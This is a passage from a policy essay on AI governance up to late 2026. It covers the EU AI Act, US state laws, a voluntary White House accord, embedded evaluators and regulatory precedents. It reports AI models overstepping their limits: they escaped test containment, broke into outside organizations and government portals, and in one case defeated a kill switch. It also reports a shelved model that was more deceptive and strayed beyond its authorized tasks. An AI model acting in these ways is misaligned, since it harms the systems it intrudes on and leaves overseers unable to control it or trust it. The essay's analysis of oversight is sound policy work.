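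Testing also gets harder as models improve, because once a model gets nearly everything right on a test, the test can't show how much more the model could do. In its August risk report, Anthropic lowered its confidence in its assessment for this reason, according to Benzinga (2026). Harder tests are expensive. Timing just two people on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of expert work, and the tasks might become too easy for the models within months.

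AI developers, like drug companies, learn what their product does by testing it. But a drug's molecule stays the same after approval, while a model can become more capable if someone gives it better tools or more computing time. A law that lists forbidden capabilities in advance will therefore probably miss some, and a regulator may have to review a model again after approving it.

### What forecasters disagree about

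METR's assessment changed several forecasts within days. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that it implies a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI alone. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of that by November below 4%. They now expect that, unless developers deliberately slow down, at some point in 2027 a company would rather keep its automated researchers than the best human research team in the world. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. They have long expected fast progress, and their new forecasts depend heavily on METR's guess about the role of AI, but they recently underestimated progress, as Cotra did.

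In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026), another researcher who studies AI takeoff, now expects AI to automate AI research sooner. He is less sure whether progress would then keep accelerating until it produced superintelligence. For that to happen, each improvement in the models has to yield enough extra research to produce the next one, and researchers, human or artificial, need computing power for their experiments. The twofold speed-up suggests that computing power isn't a severe limit yet. It could become one later, and some new methods may work only on larger models that companies don't yet have the computing power to train.

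*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details. Whether computing power will become a bottleneck matters a great deal to lawmakers. If better software is enough to sustain the acceleration, the most important year of AI development could pass while a bill is still in committee, with little for outsiders to see. If computing power becomes the limit, progress will depend more on the construction of data centers, which takes years and is hard to hide from a government.

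## What have governments managed to do so far?

By December 2026 the European Union was enforcing a binding law on frontier models, a few US states had passed narrower ones, and Congress had passed no general law on AI. All of them faced the same technology, so its pace of development can't fully explain why some fell further behind than others.

### The EU's AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal sorted AI systems by what people used them for. It banned a few uses, put strict conditions on "high-risk" ones such as screening job applicants, and left most others alone. A model that could write both software and legal briefs had no obvious place in that scheme. ChatGPT came out on November 30, 2022, a week before the member states' governments settled their position on the bill. The European Parliament added duties for the underlying models in June 2023,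 and France, Germany and Italy then resisted binding rules for them. Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023, after fighting over the issue into the final weeks, as Emborg wrote on Verfassungsblog.

The EU agreed on rules for general-purpose models about a year after ChatGPT's release, which is quick for 27 countries and a parliament. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, the duties for these models began on August 2, 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. About half of the 63 months between the Act's proposal and the start of those enforcement powers came after the agreement.

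The Act places its strictest duties on developers of the most advanced models. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations belongs in this group. These developers must assess and reduce risks of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists loss of control among those risks, along with cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear incidents. Developers must also tell the Commission when they know they are developing such a model. The Commission can demand information and access, order a company to restrict or recall a model, and fine the company up to 3% of its global yearly sales or €15 million, whichever is higher.

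The Commission planned to rely on warnings from a panel of independent scientists during the year between the duties taking effect and its enforcement powers beginning, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap*. But it did not appoint the panel's 60 members until June 1, 2026, ten months into that year (European Commission, 2026, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*).

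In May 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software for the Ruby programming language. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the EU's AI Act required OpenAI to report the incident, and the European Commission has acknowledged that the company didn't. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach 12 days before the Commission's powers to enforce the Act began.

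Other parts of the Act have fallen behind schedule. Most of the high-risk rules were due in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, in some cases until August 2028, partly because the technical standards companies would need weren't ready. Parekh reports that the EU has delayed some of the key rules. The delay did not change when the enforcement powers over general-purpose models take effect.

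### A test case for the research exemption

The Commission used its new powers within weeks. It sent information requests to more than 30 AI providers, asking how they secured their models, whether they allowed outside testing, and how they monitored models after release. One question was whether the models ran in environments they couldn't break out of (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*).

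OpenAI and Anthropic faced closer scrutiny. During tests that summer, a Claude model had reached the internet and attacked three outside organizations. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the Commission's AI Office, but the office judged them insufficient and made formal requests, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), which Constantin summarizes. On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or delay them until January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026).

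The Act's exemption for research and testing before release may give the companies a good defense. A Chinese legal commentary, Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), points out the same problem in the Act's definitions, which exclude models used only for research or prototyping before release and make a company a "provider" only once it puts a model on the market. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, so its application to unreleased models is unclear.

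The Commission replies that a developer's duties begin with the model's large pre-training run and last until its retirement. This makes sense for a model that eventually goes on sale, since a company can hardly assess the risks of training afterwards. It is harder to apply to a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. But Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that companies can't assume that a model they keep in-house is exempt. One of the Act's explanatory passages supports that argument, because it exempts a model used for purely internal processes only if those processes aren't essential to serving customers and don't affect anyone's rights. The exemption also doesn't cover testing "in real world conditions", although its drafters were probably thinking of planned trials, and OpenAI had intended a closed test.

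According to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission might instead treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research. It would probably have an easier case if a company went on to sell the model. Companies' duty to report incidents is also uncertain. Herbosch (2026) concludes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face breach, but that the duty may not cover future incidents.

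Even a clear win for the Commission might change little. Harshvardhan Pandit, of Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a company could say it had shut down the offending model and was now using another. Pandit would rather regulators spell out what a company must do after an incident, such as disconnecting its models from the internet until it has fixed the problem.

### Congress and the states

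The United States has no general federal law on AI, but Congress can pass narrower ones. The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated images. It became law in May 2025, four months after its sponsors reintroduced it, and only two members of the House voted against it.

Bills on frontier safety have not had the same success. After the Hugging Face breach, Representative Ted Lieu introduced a bill to require a "kill switch" for AI models but couldn't get enough support, according to Parekh. A provision in the draft testing bill from Trahan and Obernolte also divides Congress. The provision would override many state AI laws, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

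Companies and their allies in Congress argue that 50 different sets of rules would be unworkable. Opponents reply that Congress wants to cancel the only existing rules without replacing them. In May 2025 the House voted to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed that provision in July by 99 votes to 1. In a December 2025 executive order, Trump directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that had them. But a president can't repeal a state law, so the states' main safety laws survived.

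In September 2025, California passed the first US state law on frontier AI safety, SB 53, which relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers must publish and follow a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, and publish a report with each new frontier model. The law also protects employees who warn of serious dangers. A year earlier, Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stronger bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their models.

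New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version would have barred companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after negotiating changes that brought it much closer to California's law.

| | EU AI Act (most advanced models) | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
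|---|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Revenue threshold for the main duties | None | $500 million a year | $500 million a year |
| Main duties | Assess and reduce systemic risks; test and secure models | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report on new models | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | "Without undue delay" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
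| Maximum penalty | 3% of global sales or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Proposal to enforcement | April 2021 to August 2026 | January 2025 to January 2026 | March 2025 to January 2027 |

California passed its law in one year, while the EU took more than five, but California's law is much weaker. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company large enough to face it. Kornbluh notes that Anthropic went public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Neither state requires a company to get approval before releasing a model.

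The state laws do have one advantage over the EU's. SB 53 explicitly covers models that a company uses only internally. It requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of any assessment of the catastrophic risks from such use. Huxiu describes an Illinois law that goes a little further by also regulating development, though its main disclosure duties still begin when a company deploys a model.

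But SB 53 treats a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury. Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face breach, so OpenAI might not have had to report it in California, unless the breach fell under a separate provision on models that deceive their developers.

### The federal testing center

The US government has a body that tests frontier models. The Biden administration founded it as the AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. The Trump administration has renamed it twice, most recently as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It has no power to block a model, and companies take part voluntarily.

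Kornbluh compares the center's budget of about $10 million a year with "the $2.1 billion the FDA spends overseeing drugs". The $10 million figure is about right. Congress provided up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which members of Congress ask for full funding for NIST's AI work, gives the same figure. Two NIST officials, Gates and Szakal, put it at $11 million in *NIST Budget Update* (2026), and IFP, a Washington think tank, gives an operational budget of $15 million.

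Kornbluh's figure of $2.1 billion for the drug program is out of date. The Food and Drug Administration's human drugs program has $2.498 billion for fiscal 2026 and the equivalent of 6,929 full-time staff, according to the FDA's *Fiscal Year 2027 Food and Drug Administration*. Kornbluh gives no source, but the figure matches the program's 2022 budget of $2.116 billion, as reported in the Congressional Research Service's *The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Budget* (2026). With current figures, the drug program has 227 to 250 times as much money as the testing center, so Kornbluh's ratio of 210 is slightly too low.

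The comparison is still a little unfair. Drug companies pay about 73% of the program's budget in fees, and taxpayers contribute $685 million. The program also reviews thousands of products and checks the quality of drugs already on the market, while the center tests a small number of models. Britain's AI Security Institute is a closer comparison because it does similar work. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, says that the American center gets about an eighth as much, which implies roughly $80 million for the British one.

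The administration has asked Congress to raise the center's budget to $28 million for fiscal 2027. In June a House committee unanimously approved a bill by Obernolte that would authorize $20 million a year. Obernolte called the sum insufficient and offered an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody knew the right number yet. Even if the bill becomes law, Congress will have to appropriate the money separately.

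The center has problems besides money. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and since then the head of NIST has been acting director. The center also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Reuters reported in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) that in October the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. Former officials told the Associated Press that staff had also been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that politics will now bias the center's findings. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the center more influence and money.

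### Britain, China and chip exports

Britain has gone furthest in testing. It founded an institute to test AI models in November 2023, a year after ChatGPT came out, and by the end of 2025 the institute had tested more than 30 advanced models. In 2024 it worked with its American counterpart to examine OpenAI's o1 before release. A government can therefore build expertise within a couple of years. But the institute depends on the companies' cooperation, because no British law requires them to give it access. The Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful models before it won the 2024 election, but more than two years later the government had postponed the bill.

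China has issued narrow rules quickly. Its internet regulator published draft rules for generative AI services in April 2023, and the final version took effect that August. Providers whose services could influence public opinion have to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The rules exempt companies that develop AI without offering it to the Chinese public, which leaves much the same gap as Europe's rules do. A general AI law appeared in the government's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, but China hadn't passed one by late 2026.

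American controls on chip exports are the best evidence that a democracy can act quickly. On October 7, 2022, the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them, and the rule was fully in effect within two weeks. The department didn't have to publish a draft and wait for comments, because export controls are largely exempt from that process. Nvidia designed slightly slower chips that complied with the limits, and the department took a year to restrict those too.

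Rules that one department can write quickly are also easy to undo. The Trump administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and agreed to allow them again in July. Enforcement has been slower than rulemaking. Kornbluh accuses the Commerce Department of failing to act for a year on the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of smuggling chips to China.

### Unable, short of staff, or unwilling

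People who call governments too slow may mean that governments can't act in time, lack the staff and money, or don't want to act.

The research exemption is mostly a case of inability. The drafters built the Act around products on the market, and an amendment would have to go back through the Parliament and the member states. The EU has a partial remedy in delegated acts, which let the Commission change certain details of a law without repeating the full procedure. Emborg recommended them in 2023 for this reason, while admitting that they leave elected politicians with less control. The Commission can use a delegated act to update the training threshold, but not to rewrite the exemption.

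American agencies face a different obstacle. Kornbluh points out that the Supreme Court has told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of the law and has let the president fire the heads of most independent agencies. An agency that stretches an old statute to cover a new risk is now more likely to lose in court. Congress could solve this by writing clearer statutes.

Europe is short of staff. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers began. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* counted 40 people working on AI safety in June. They have to oversee more than 30 providers. Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the AI Office already had the legal powers but needed political backing, resources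 and expertise to use them.

In Washington, the main obstacle is unwillingness rather than a shortage of money. According to Gates and Szakal's figures, Congress put $663 million into local projects through NIST's 2026 budget, about 60 times what the AI center received. It could have afforded a testing institute the size of Britain's. Trump has called AI safety risks a "hoax", and his administration worked on an order against state AI laws when it could have worked on a federal law. The government has shown with its chip controls that it can act when it considers something urgent.

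Some of this reluctance has causes other than the difficulty of keeping up with the technology. Trump argues that regulation would hurt innovation and let China get ahead, and many governments share the fear of falling behind. Parekh recalls President Emmanuel Macron of France warning that if the United States and China have all the leading AI companies, Europe may end up with the best regulations in the world and nothing to regulate. A government may also hold back because it doubts the danger, as Dickinson and Rinehart would advise in many cases.

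Whether governments are unable or unwilling to regulate AI matters for the argument that they must slow it down, rely on the leading companies or forbid it because they can't write rules in time. A mandatory pause or a ban also needs a government willing to pass and enforce it. If unwillingness is the main obstacle to a testing law in Washington, it will be a bigger obstacle to a ban.

### What voters asked for

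Americans have wanted more regulation than Congress has given them. In a Gallup survey in spring 2025, 80% of adults said that the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly. Parekh cites a New York Times poll from 2026 in which 61% of likely voters opposed building the data centers that power AI. That poll is weaker evidence of demand for safety laws, because people also object to data centers over electricity prices, water and noise. Supporting a rule in a survey also takes little effort, and doesn't show that anyone would change their vote over it.

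In the November 2026 midterms, Democrats won both houses of Congress. Kornbluh thinks voters made clear that they were tired of "tech titans living by different rules" and wanted the government to step in. The result fits that reading but doesn't prove it, since midterm voters are usually judging the president and the economy too.

The federal government has so far produced an executive order, a voluntary accord and a testing center with no permanent director. The states have done more, though most of their laws require companies to disclose risks without stopping them from taking those risks. The new Congress takes office in January 2027, and Trump can veto whatever it passes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, so a frontier AI law would need either the president's signature or a large number of Republican votes.

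## What happens if safety is left to the leading companies?

With no federal law in place, the leading companies already write most of the safety rules for frontier AI in the United States. Whether that is reckless depends on who else takes part. Delegation covers very different arrangements, from a company making a promise at a press conference to a company with government inspectors in the building.

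| Form of delegation | Who sets the rules | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary promise | The companies, often at a government's request | Usually nobody, though journalists and researchers may look | Bad publicity |
| Written safety framework | Each company | Its own staff and board | Whatever the company decides, plus a possible fine in California |
| Company rules with outside checks | Each company | Evaluators the company has chosen | The evaluators can publish criticism or leave |
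| Exclusive license or public-private project | The government, by law or contract | Government officials | The government can withdraw the license or take over the work |

Voluntary promises are the easiest to get. In the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), companies said they intended to keep their promises until regulations covering much the same issues came into force. Three years later, no such federal regulations exist, so on paper those promises still apply. The newest set dates from December 2026, according to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft were among the signers of ten "Dumfries House Principles", which a nonprofit drafted after King Charles III hosted a meeting in Scotland.

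A written safety framework is more specific. In it, a company names capabilities that would make a model dangerous, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and says what safeguards such a model would need. METR proposed the idea in 2023, and sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to each publish one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that such policies include conditions for halting development if the safeguards aren't good enough. But in these policies, the companies expressed only an intention to explore outside oversight. Their Seoul pledge on accountability, reprinted in *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, is mostly about internal roles and resources.

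California's SB 53 makes these frameworks partly enforceable, since the state can punish a company for violating its own framework. But each company still decides what its framework says, so the state can't punish it for making weak commitments.

The best precedents for an exclusive license come from outside AI. In 1962 Congress created Comsat, a private company that handled America's share of international satellite communications. The public could buy its shares, and the president appointed three of its fifteen directors. An exclusive license gives a government much more control, but the government may hesitate to punish a company when nobody else can do the work. Depending on one company also makes regulatory capture easier.

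### The case for relying on the companies

The people who train a model know more about it than any official does, and they see it months before anyone else. A company can also halt a training run in an afternoon or rewrite its safety tests in a week, without a comment period or a lawsuit. It has access to the unreleased models that Europe's AI Act may not cover. There are also few companies to supervise.

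After signing the September accord, Trump told reporters that the models were very complex and hard for an outsider to get into, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers the accord a positive step in many ways but warns that it leaves other questions about frontier AI open.

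A company may have the knowledge and speed to manage safety well and still not use them for that. It can drop a safety rule as quickly as it adopted it. So the case for leaving safety to companies must also include a reason to expect them to behave well.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a strategy he calls the "Race to the Top". A company adopts a responsible practice, and talented people choose to work there because of it. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. After a few recruits have done this, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media can have a similar effect. The strategy works best for a company that is ahead, because others have more reason to copy it, but Amodei acknowledges that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

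This mechanism is plausible for practices that are easy to adopt and easy to see, such as publishing a risk report. It should be much weaker for a practice that shortens a company's lead by months, because a rival that doesn't copy it gains that time. Amodei doesn't think good examples are enough. In the same essay he proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and limit the speed of development.

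In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests letting one or more private companies develop AGI while people, pension funds and governments around the world buy shares in them. The host country, presumably the United States, would still tax and regulate the companies, and foreign investors would get stronger protection against having their shares seized. Bostrom contrasts this with a national project like the Manhattan Project and with international bodies such as CERN, the European physics laboratory.

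His proposal uses existing corporate law and stock markets, so governments wouldn't have to design a new institution in a hurry. A country that owned part of the leading company would also share in the profits, which might give it less reason to start a rival project or sabotage the company's.

But the people with the most money could buy the most shares, and a share doesn't necessarily bring much influence. At Meta, for example, Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes with a small minority of the stock. Shareholders also want returns, and they have no special ability to notice that a model is unsafe. Bostrom's plan mainly addresses who benefits from AGI and whether countries will fight over it. For safety, it still needs a regulator, or companies that regulate themselves well.

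### The White House Accord, clause by clause

On September 29, 2026, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six executives: Amodei of Anthropic, Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The main text fits on one page, and webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces most of it. The signatories state that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely, then commit to four layers of controls.

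1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also ensures that the models don't hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
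4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that problems get fixed.

The promise to prevent hacking has no exemption for research, so it would cover a breach like the one in July, which Europe's AI Act may not cover. But the signatories set no level of danger at which a company must stop training a model or keep it off the market. They also don't mention recursive self-improvement, although the open-ended list of risks could include it.

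Banks have used a similar division of labor for years, with some staff managing risks and others checking their work. Unlike the leading AI companies, banks also have government examiners who can read their internal reports and order changes.

The pact's outside audits may not show whether a company's controls are strict enough. According to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended". The company decides what is intended, so if it designs lax controls and they work as designed, an auditor could truthfully give a favorable report. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) adds that companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and don't have to publish the findings.

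Board oversight is also a weaker check at some companies than at others. Zuckerberg said after the signing that the committee would be part of each company's own board, and at Meta he has enough votes to replace the directors.

In the accord, the companies also agree to meet regularly and update their safety standards as models improve, and they say that it may eventually make sense to turn the four layers into law. According to *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already been meeting since July to plan a body of their own, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They hoped to launch it by early 2027, antitrust law permitting, and one of its tasks would be to decide how companies report incidents.

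No public body receives the reports, and nobody can impose a penalty. Trump called the accord "morally binding". The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, mentioned "consequences" for companies that broke it but didn't specify them. Trump also floated a ten-person committee to oversee the industry, without naming its members or powers. Safety advocates objected that a morally binding agreement isn't the same as an enforceable one (The News International, *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?*, 2026).

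A company's safety promise may still have some legal force. The Federal Trade Commission has long taken action against companies that break their published privacy policies, on the theory that a false promise deceives customers. It could try the same with a safety promise. Duball notes, however, that when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with AI's misuse, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but left out the commission.

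The companies and the White House differed over how much the accord had achieved. Zuckerberg and Amodei called it a start. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, took this to mean that Sacks considered the job done.

### Evaluators inside the companies

The accord doesn't specify how much an outside evaluator gets to see. Anthropic had already gone further. In September, Amodei promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, that METR had started. These embedded evaluators are supposed to narrow the gap between what a company knows about its models and what outsiders know.

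METR placed six employees at Anthropic, which gave them company equipment, desks and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) emphasizes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, but it can require them to remove confidential details. Anthropic also says evaluators shouldn't own equity in the company they evaluate. Anthropic works with two other evaluators, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, which have less access and more limited rights to publish.

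OpenAI announced a similar program in mid-November with four organizations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication.

METR's November reports on Anthropic were an early test of embedding evaluators in AI companies. METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the early warning threshold, which is good evidence that embedded evaluators can publish unwelcome findings.

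The redactions are more troubling. Anthropic said it cut so much of METR's key evidence to withhold information that could speed up other AI developers. This is reasonable, and arguably a safety concern, since a published shortcut would help everyone go faster. METR had negotiated the right to say when Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on it, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. So readers know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgment of evidence that, by METR's own account, often had several plausible interpretations. A government scientist with a legal right to the full version could at least give a second opinion.

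Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejected the idea of this arrangement a month before it began. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works out of a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR, because an accountant can't normally audit someone they have lived with or dated. Gyges also thinks METR has too few people and only as much authority as Anthropic chooses to give it.

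METR's lack of authority is the most serious problem. Social ties are hard to avoid in a field where few people have the necessary skills, and METR could hire more staff. But Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, and those supervisors represent a government, so a bank can't ask them to leave. If METR found something alarming and Anthropic ignored it, METR could publish what the redactions allowed and withdraw its staff, but that would leave nobody monitoring the company.

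Evaluators also need good tests. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes.

### What the companies have done so far

OpenAI provides the best evidence for trusting the companies and some of the strongest evidence against it. In September 2026 it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, though no law required it to. Reuters reported that the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. According to The Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks.

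The company also paused training twice, first after the Hugging Face breach and again in September, when a model escaped containment and its kill switch failed, according to a TechSpot headline. No legislature could have reacted within days, and pausing a training run is expensive. Basu reports that Altman also postponed OpenAI's plans to go public until it could "make confident safety decisions".

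These decisions came late. Months before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI employees warned management that nobody was adequately monitoring the new models during tests, according to a New York Times investigation that Görgen summarizes. They were told that testing had to move quickly to meet the release schedule. The employees said Brockman, who later signed the accord for OpenAI, was responsible for day-to-day security decisions. Duball adds that the newspaper had seen company emails in which executives called for faster testing.

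OpenAI was also slow to find and disclose some of the damage. It didn't notice that its agents had accessed websites of the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission in the middle of the year until researchers at Transluce found the intrusions. In June another of its agents broke into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system. Görgen writes that OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government only on September 10, through a public mailbox. Days later it published its own protocol for reporting incidents, along with a list of incidents that omitted the Australian case. OpenAI has since apologized.

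Other companies reported their failures more readily. Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached outside systems during tests, and Meta disclosed an incident of its own (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Outsiders can't tell how many incidents the companies missed, but the Transluce discovery suggests that they missed at least one.

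Leading AI companies have a poor record of keeping written commitments under competitive pressure. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on how to control superintelligent AI. It dissolved the team in May 2024, and Fortune reported that year that the team had never received the promised computing power. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework that let it relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, although it promised to announce any such change. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro before publishing details of its safety tests. Google said it was honoring the commitments.

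Anthropic's change was the most important. In 2023 the company promised not to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Time reported that it dropped that promise in February 2026, arguing that it wouldn't help anyone for Anthropic to stop while competitors raced ahead. Under the new policy, Anthropic committed to a delay only if it was leading the race and considered the risk of catastrophe significant. It promised more public reporting in exchange.

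Anthropic may have been right that stopping alone would have achieved little. If so, a company's promise to stop is least reliable in a close race, which is also when companies have the strongest reasons to cut corners. Amodei says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue and parts of its lead for its mission, and the shelved OpenAI model shows that a company can accept a delay of several weeks. Neither company has yet shown that it would accept being overtaken.

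Lawsuits may add some pressure. The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology has filed a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, arguing that the company is responsible even though its models acted autonomously. Anthropic warned prospective investors that it too might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims". But it is unclear which laws apply, and a court will rule only after the harm has occurred.

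### Boeing and the 737 MAX

American aviation shows how delegation can work for decades and then fail. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has never had enough engineers to inspect every part of every new aircraft, so it authorizes some of the manufacturers' employees to approve designs on its behalf. In 2019 its acting head told Congress that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. Flying became very safe under this system.

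The FAA used to select those employees individually, and they reported to FAA engineers. Under rules the agency adopted in 2005 and applied to Boeing from 2009, the company chose and managed them. A few dozen FAA staff oversaw about 1,500 people at Boeing.

Boeing was then trying to catch up with a new Airbus model, and it wanted airlines to be able to fly the 737 MAX without retraining their pilots in a simulator. The plane had new software called MCAS, which relied on one sensor at a time and pushed the nose down when that sensor indicated it was pointing too high. Boeing made MCAS much more powerful during development, but the FAA officials who decided on pilot training didn't know that, and they agreed to leave MCAS out of the manual. Faulty sensor readings triggered the software on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

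Boeing later admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a criminal charge. The House Transportation Committee's final report (2020) describes other Boeing employees, with delegated authority, who knew of safety concerns and didn't pass them on to the FAA. In a 2016 company survey that the committee obtained, 39% of respondents in such roles perceived undue pressure from the company.

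Congress kept delegation afterwards, but it required the FAA to resume approving the individual employees, banned managers from interfering with them, and made manufacturers disclose more about safety-critical systems.

### The nuclear industry's institute

In March 1979 a nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Very little radiation escaped, but the companies that ran nuclear plants realized that one badly run plant could destroy the whole industry. By the end of the year they had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to police one another. The title of political scientist Joseph Rees's book about INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), refers to this shared risk.

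About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes experienced staff from other companies' plants, who know where to look and what people tend to hide. INPO then grades the plant. It keeps the grades from the public but shares them with the heads of the other companies at an annual meeting, where nobody wants to have the lowest grade. A poor grade can also raise a plant's insurance premiums. Emergency shutdowns became much rarer over the following decades, though better regulation and more experience presumably helped too.

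The institute also had the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which keeps its own inspectors at every plant and can order a plant to close. Rees's account of Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, shows why that backing mattered. INPO criticized the plant for years, and its owner did little. In 1987 the NRC shut it down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner's board a scathing assessment, and the top executives soon left.

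Even this combination can fail. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a football-sized hole into the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining. INPO's inspections had not prevented the damage, and the NRC had let the owner postpone the inspection that would have revealed it sooner.

### When delegation works

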